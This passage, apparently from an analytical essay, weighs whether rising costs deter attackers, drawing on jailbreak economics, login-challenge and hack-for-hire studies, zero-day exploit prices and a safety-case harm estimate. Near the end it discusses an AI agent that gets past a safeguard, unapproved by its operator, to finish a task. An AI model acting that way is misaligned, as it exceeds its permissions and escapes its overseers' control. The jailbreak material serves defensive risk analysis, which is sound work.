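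The second condition is that the number of weaknesses is infinite. A program that never changes has a finite number of flaws, though most programs keep changing. A language model can receive too many possible wordings for anyone to check them all. The defender's best hope is that most jailbreaks belong to a limited number of types, and that fixing one example stops the others of that type. Peng and colleagues' results give this some support, at least for the six types they tested.

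### How long restricted access lasts

An attacker can use cheap labour only if she can get the model that provides it. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations, mostly suppliers of important software and infrastructure, so they could fix their systems first. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was planning a similar limited release. Socher would prefer the opposite approach because he thinks defenders can predict attacks more easily when both sides have the same open models.

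The restriction may have given defenders only a few months. In May 2026, Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* noted that AISI had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already generally available, comparable in capability to Mythos. The same month, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at the level of Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. IAPS cites an estimate that Chinese models were seven months behind American ones.

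Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that in AISI's tests, Mythos Preview couldn't reliably carry out attacks on well-defended networks by itself, so access to the model alone didn't guarantee attackers success against such networks.

In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that block dangerous requests. Simon Willison's Weblog quotes Anthropic as saying that a separate model, Claude Mythos 5, has the same capabilities without those classifiers. An attacker who can't get Mythos 5 could therefore look for a way to jailbreak Fable 5. If she finds one, she can spread its cost over every vulnerability she uses the model to find.

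## Which attackers a rising cost stops

A jailbreak that costs $50,000 to find is cheap for an intelligence service but far more than most students can afford, so whether the cost a safeguard imposes stops an attack depends on the threat model.

### Scalable and targeted attacks

Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, divides attacks by how their cost grows with the number of people attacked. In a scalable attack, the cost hardly depends on that number. Phishing, which uses fake messages to trick people into giving up their passwords, is a common example. Once the equipment is in place, sending 10 million e-mails costs little more than sending 5 million, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*. A targeted attack takes work for each victim, so the attacker reaches far fewer people and has to choose victims worth much more than average.

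Suppose a phishing campaign reaches 10 million people and one in 100,000 of them loses $500. The attacker makes $50,000, or half a cent for each person she contacts, so any new cost above half a cent per person wipes out her profit. A targeted attacker who expects to make $20,000 from one company director can pay four million times as much per person and still break even.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) shows how an attack can work on one person but lose money when tried on many. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally let an attacker into their bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names costs far more than the information is worth. *Security, Cybercrime and Scale* argues that many technically possible attacks on ordinary internet users are economically infeasible for the same reason.

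A flat charge of one cent per message would therefore stop the phishing campaign if the attacker had to pay it. A steeply rising charge is meant for attackers who want more from each request, but they also have more reason to pay.

Targeted attackers depend on knowing which victims are valuable. If only one director in 100 is worth $20,000 and the attacker can't tell which, each is worth $200 to her on average, so a cost of $300 per victim would deter her.

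The table gives rough threat models for five kinds of attacker. A real threat model would need estimates for the particular service and harm.

| Attacker | Value of success | Budget | Alternatives | Easiest way to avoid a steep charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk opportunist | Cents per target | Small, and has to earn it back | Other victims or scams | Hijacked machines, many accounts |
| Novice seeking dangerous knowledge | May be very high, but not in money | Savings and spare time | Open-weight models, published sources | A jailbreak someone else found |
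| Organised criminal | The expected profit | Grows with past profits | Other victims or crimes | Stolen accounts, reuse |
| State | Can be millions of dollars | Millions of dollars | Its own models, theft, spies | Almost any |
| Autonomous AI agent | Depends on its goal | Whatever it can spend or reach | Other tools it can use | Rapid splitting and repetition |

### The same obstacle for bots, phishers and targeted attackers

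Google's login system shows how the same obstacle affects different attackers. The system scores each login and, if one looks suspicious, asks for further proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) covers over 350,000 real attempts to hijack accounts in 2018 by bots, phishers and people targeting particular victims.

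The table shows the percentage of challenges that attackers did not pass. A dash means there were too few cases to report.

| What Google asked for | Bots | Phishers | Targeted attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tap on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| A code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| A code sent to a backup e-mail address | 100% | 92% | – |
| The owner's recovery phone number | 100% | 26% | 50% |

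Bots failed the challenge even when any working phone number would have been accepted, probably because phone numbers are expensive to get in bulk. But some bots may never have tried to pass it, because they were only checking whether a stolen password worked.

Targeted attackers passed 24% of the text-message challenges, six times the phishers' rate, and 10% of the phone prompts, ten times the phishers' rate. Doerfler and colleagues suggest that targeted attackers had better tools and could spend more time on each victim. The sample was small, with 453 challenges for 214 accounts, and the margin of error for the phone prompt was 9 percentage points.

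These percentages may also overstate the protection. Attackers could sometimes skip a challenge and try another, and the study counted each skipped challenge as a failed one. Targeted attackers skipped 43% of the phone prompts.

Targeted attackers also kept trying, through up to nine challenges in successful attacks and up to 12 in unsuccessful ones before they gave up. An attacker with an independent 24% chance of passing each text-message challenge would have a 56% chance of getting in within three tries.

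Security keys did better, stopping every attack they faced in the study, including both targeted ones. A security key is a small physical device that doesn't work with a fake login page, so the owner can't be tricked into handing over a usable code. Two targeted attacks are too few to establish a success rate, but more patience doesn't help an attacker get a fake page to work with the key.

The challenges also burdened honest users. When Google gave people optional challenges on devices they normally used, only 35% completed the phone prompt and 45% the text-message code. Over 97% of users who faced a challenge still got into their accounts within a short time. A bank might accept that delay more readily than a service people use for a few seconds at a time.

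### What it costs to hire a hacker

Someone who can't get past a login challenge may be able to pay a specialist. For *Hack for Hire*, Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues posed as customers and contacted 27 services that offered to break into e-mail accounts. The targets were Gmail accounts that the researchers had created for fictional people, with Google's cooperation, and set up to require text-message codes.

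Ten services didn't reply, nine refused the work, three were scams and only five made a real attempt. Some that refused claimed they no longer attacked Gmail, though they still advertised the service. Google's defences may have made the work unprofitable, which would be deterrence, or the services may have been unable to do it at any price.

The remaining services charged more for the extra difficulty, generally about doubling their price when they learned that an account required a second proof of identity. One service advertised $123 but charged $383. Another raised its advertised price for any Gmail account from $123 in 2017 to $384 in October 2018, while charging $77 for an account with the Russian provider Mail.ru.

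Better protection is one possible reason for the increase. Another, as Mirian and colleagues point out, is that a service with fewer customers has to recover more of its fixed costs from each of them.

Few people seem to have bought these attacks. Google identified 372 accounts that three of the services had targeted over seven months, while ordinary phishing kits affected more than 12 million users each year. The 372 accounts are a minimum, because Google couldn't see targets who ignored the fake messages. Still, the higher price may well have put off customers with little to gain.

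For the remaining buyers, a few hundred dollars may be a modest price for one person's private mail. They can't save money by attacking a Mail.ru account if the person they want to spy on uses Gmail. The services advertised one price per e-mail provider, which rose with the strength of the provider's security but not necessarily with the harm an attack could do. An account with access to a company's finances could cost the same as one full of holiday photographs.

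Organised criminals probably come closest to the attacker in the economic model, who compares expected gains with costs. A price of $384 per account would deter a fraud ring that makes $200 per account, but a ring that makes $1,000 could still profit and might only switch to richer victims.

### What governments pay to break into phones

Governments pay far more for attacks on phones. These attacks often rely on zero-days, software flaws that the maker doesn't know about. Brokers buy exploits for these flaws and usually resell them to government agencies or contractors, according to 9to5Mac.

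The brokers' offers have risen a great deal as phones have become harder to attack. In 2015, the broker Zerodium offered $500,000 for a complete remote attack on an iPhone, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of press reports, court records and leaked documents. Zerodium later offered $2 million for one that required no action by the phone's owner. In *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising*, Schneier took the rising prices as a sign of both growing demand and better security. More recently, Crowdfense, another broker, offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits, Security Affairs reported.

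Prices can also fall for reasons unrelated to a defender's plans. 9to5Mac (2019) reported that Zerodium had cut its offer for one kind of iPhone attack from $1.5 million to $1 million because so many researchers were selling that kind.

A broker's advertised offer also doesn't show what it actually pays. In 2023, the Russian broker Operation Zero offered $20 million, which SecurityWeek compared with up to $2.5 million from Zerodium and $3 million from Crowdfense. According to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*, Operation Zero later reduced its offer to $2.5 million, and it paid about $1.3 million in total for eight exploits that Peter Williams had stolen from his employer, the American defence contractor L3Harris.

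The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* gives a higher price for the tools Williams sold, "up to $4 million". Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* (2026) puts the contractor's estimated losses at $35 million. Even at the higher price, the buyer paid less than an eighth of that amount. A state can therefore pay far less for an attack than the estimated cost of developing it.

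Defenders can bid for exploits too. In October 2025, Apple doubled its top reward for reporting the most advanced kind of attack to $2 million, and bonuses can take the total above $5 million, according to MacRumors' *Apple Introduces $2M Bug Bounty for Spyware-Level Exploits* (2025). Larger rewards may force brokers to pay more without slowing honest users, but Apple has to keep paying for them.

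Governments have continued to pay for access to phones. The compilation reports that the FBI paid $900,000 in 2016 to get into a single iPhone. That is more than five times $160,000, the minimum cost of finding a universal jailbreak implied by Anthropic's 2025 bounty test. The compilation also shows that the US immigration agency's annual purchases from Cellebrite, which sells phone-unlocking tools, rose from $4.95 million in 2021 to $11.11 million in 2025.

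The market was still active in 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Уязвимость в iPhone нашли не для того, чтобы закрыть*, describes a lawsuit filed in July by Magnet Forensics, which makes phone-hacking tools for police and other government customers. The company accused a former contractor of passing details of an iPhone flaw to a competitor, whose publication of those details might lead Apple to fix the flaw.

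In September, Apple patched another flaw that attackers might have used against selected people. Kovacs (2026), in *Apple Patches Zero-Day Linked to 'Extremely Sophisticated Attack'*, reports that Meta discovered it. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Apple patches CoreGraphics zero-day used in 'extremely sophisticated' targeted attacks*, calls it the second such case that year. Such attacks are consistent with a well-funded buyer, but they don't prove that a government was responsible.

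Higher prices clearly haven't made governments leave the market, but none of this evidence shows how many attacks they gave up because of the price. A police force that can afford ten unlocks instead of a hundred, for example, may use them only in serious cases.

Once a government has paid for access, the price per person can also fall as it attacks more people. The table uses a 2016 price list from NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the phone spyware Pegasus, as given in the compilation. The totals include a $500,000 installation fee.

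| Phones | Total price | Price per phone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.15 million | $115,000 |
| 30 | $1.40 million | $46,700 |
| 60 | $1.65 million | $27,500 |
| 110 | $1.95 million | $17,700 |

This is the opposite of a superlinear cost. Watching eleven times as many people costs only 1.7 times as much.

Expensive tools can also later reach attackers with less money. Help Net Security's *DarkSword* (2026) describes an iPhone attack kit used by a suspected Russian state group and by customers of a commercial surveillance company. The Hacker News' *DarkSword iOS Exploit Kit Uses 6 Flaws, 3 Zero-Days* (2026) says that groups with limited resources can get such tools on a second-hand market, and that DarkSword also searched for cryptocurrency wallets. Apple has fixed the flaws, so people can avoid the attack by updating their phones. The cost of discovering the flaws no longer protects those who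 don't update.

### Attackers who go elsewhere

An attacker who finds one method too difficult may switch to another. In their 1993 study of international terrorism, the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that airport metal detectors reduced hijackings, but that other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Some groups could pursue their aims without hijacking planes.

Criminologists call this kind of shift displacement, and their reviews of ordinary crime prevention are more encouraging. Guerette and Bowers (2009), for example, found that when crime moved elsewhere, less usually moved than was prevented. If a measure stops 100 burglaries and 40 happen elsewhere instead, there are still 60 fewer. Many offenders take nearby opportunities, and some won't look for another when one disappears. Someone committed to a particular attack is more likely to keep looking.

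Suppose an attacker's cheapest adequate alternative to a service costs A and is worse by an amount worth L to her. She won't pay more than A + L for the service, however much she values success.

For example, suppose an attacker could rent computers and run an open-weight model for $500, but its weaker answers would reduce the value of her attack by $1,500. She would pay up to $2,000 to use a better model. If the better model's charge in dollars is the square of the attack size, it passes $2,000 at about size 45. For larger attacks, she would switch to the open-weight model however steeply the charge rises, unless the attack isn't worth carrying out with that model either.

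The open-weight model's safeguards may add little to A, since even low-skill attackers nearly always got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards in FAR.AI's test. Someone who runs such a model on her own computer also faces no account bans or monitoring by the developer. She needs suitable hardware and enough skill to set up the model, but she can often pay someone else for both.

The main protection left is L, the difference in what the models can do. If the seven-month gap between Chinese and American models that IAPS cited applied to the ability an attacker needed, a steep charge for using the best closed models could protect that ability for about seven months. A patient attacker could wait, so the charge would mostly give defenders more time.

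An overall gap can also be misleading for a specific harm. An open-weight model may already be good enough for phishing e-mails, in which case A + L could be close to zero and any practical schedule on a closed model would at most divert the attacker. The same model may still lack the expertise for a difficult biological procedure, and its developer might have removed some dangerous material from its training data, which would keep L high for longer.

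### From attack cost to expected harm

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to turn such facts into an estimate of risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* sets out a way to estimate the risk from people with limited expertise. In its example, a hypothetical developer pays testers to attack the safeguards and measures how much effort they need. The developer combines this measurement with estimates of how many people would try to misuse the model, how soon they would give up, and how likely those who persisted would be to cause harm.

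Suppose 1,000 people a year seek dangerous help and 2% of those who get it cause serious harm. Ten of the 1,000 never give up. Among the other 990, every ten hours of work the safeguard requires makes half of those still trying drop out.

| Hours needed to get past the safeguard | Casual attackers left | Persistent attackers left | Expected harmful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 20 |
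| 40 | 62 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 80 | 4 | 10 | 0.28 |
| 160 | Almost none | 10 | 0.20 |

In this example, requiring 40 hours of work from attackers prevents 93% of the harm. Raising the requirement from 80 to 160 hours prevents very little more, because almost all the remaining attackers are persistent. Stopping them would take a requirement that exceeds their skill or budgets.

The result depends heavily on the dropout rate, which is hard to estimate because the developer can't ask real attackers how long they would keep trying. Paid testers may continue longer than a curious novice but give up sooner than someone who has planned an attack for years. The Google study recorded how many challenges targeted attackers faced before they abandoned a victim, but breaking into an e-mail account is very different from learning to make a weapon.

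Response time matters just as much. If someone publishes a jailbreak, the effort needed may fall from 40 hours to almost nothing. If the developer took 30 days to fix it, about 82 attackers would arrive in that time, assuming they arrive evenly through the year. They would cause about 1.6 harmful attacks, more than the safeguard would otherwise let through in a year. A fix within a day would reduce that to about 0.05 harmful attacks.

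The estimate should also subtract attacks that would happen anyway. If half of the 62 casual attackers could get the same help from an open-weight model, stopping those 31 on the closed model wouldn't prevent the harm they cause.

A novice's lack of skill may protect the public more than the effort required to get instructions from a model does. Someone who can't carry out a laboratory procedure won't succeed just because she has spent 40 hours obtaining instructions. But the effort requirement becomes a more important safeguard if the model can also correct her mistakes as she works, since its help would then make up for some of the skill she lacks.

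### When the attacker is an AI agent

When a person tells an AI agent to attack, a price can still deter whoever pays the bill. But an agent may also attack because it pursues an ordinary goal by means its operator didn't approve, and then nobody has decided that the attack is worth its cost.

Suppose a company gives an agent $500 to finish a task and judges it only on whether it finishes. If the agent chooses actions by that standard alone, getting past a safeguard for $400 is as good as getting past it for $4. A $600 charge would stop the agent, but only because it couldn't pay, so the charge would be a block rather than a deterrent. A flat $600 charge would work as well as one that rose steeply to $600.

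The result changes if the company also counts spending against the agent. If finishing the task earns 1,000 points and each dollar costs one point, the $400 route leaves the agent with 600 points. An honest route that costs $50 would be better even if it worked only 80% of the time, because its expected score would be 750. A steep charge can steer such an agent, but it may not follow its designers' scoring perfectly outside training.

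The charge also gives the operator a reason to supervise the agent more closely. This may be its most useful effect, since a company can respond to an unexpected bill by changing the agent's permissions. The charge works less well if the agent can use other people's accounts or computers, because the bill then goes to someone who has no control over the agent.

A fixed spending limit and restricted permissions are safer than price alone because they don't require the agent to weigh costs correctly. However, a limit on each request would still allow many small requests.

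### Conditions for a steep schedule to matter

The table lists the conditions under which a steeply rising cost can deter an attacker, with a rough judgement of whether each is likely to hold. A harm is indivisible here if the attacker can't build it up from smaller requests.

| Condition | Bulk opportunist | Novice | Organised criminal | State | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker pays | Often not, with hijacked machines | Usually | Often not, with stolen accounts | Yes, but can afford a lot | No, the operator does |
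| Every use costs money or effort | Possible, but a flat charge may be enough | Matters less if one answer is enough | Needed because of reuse | Possible, but rarely decisive | Needed because of speed |
| Failed attempts cost too | Possible if accounts are scarce | Likely to discourage many | Possible if accounts are scarce | Usually affordable | Matters if spending counts against it |
| The service links related requests | Difficult across many accounts | Easier with one account | Difficult | Very difficult | Easier with one operator account |
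| The harm is indivisible | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Depends on the task |
| There is no cheap substitute | Rarely | Sometimes, until open models catch up | Rarely | Very rarely | Depends on its permissions |
| Likely effect of steepness | Little beyond a flat charge | Some deterrence and delay | Some deterrence, much diversion | Mostly delay or diversion | Little unless it or its operator responds to cost |
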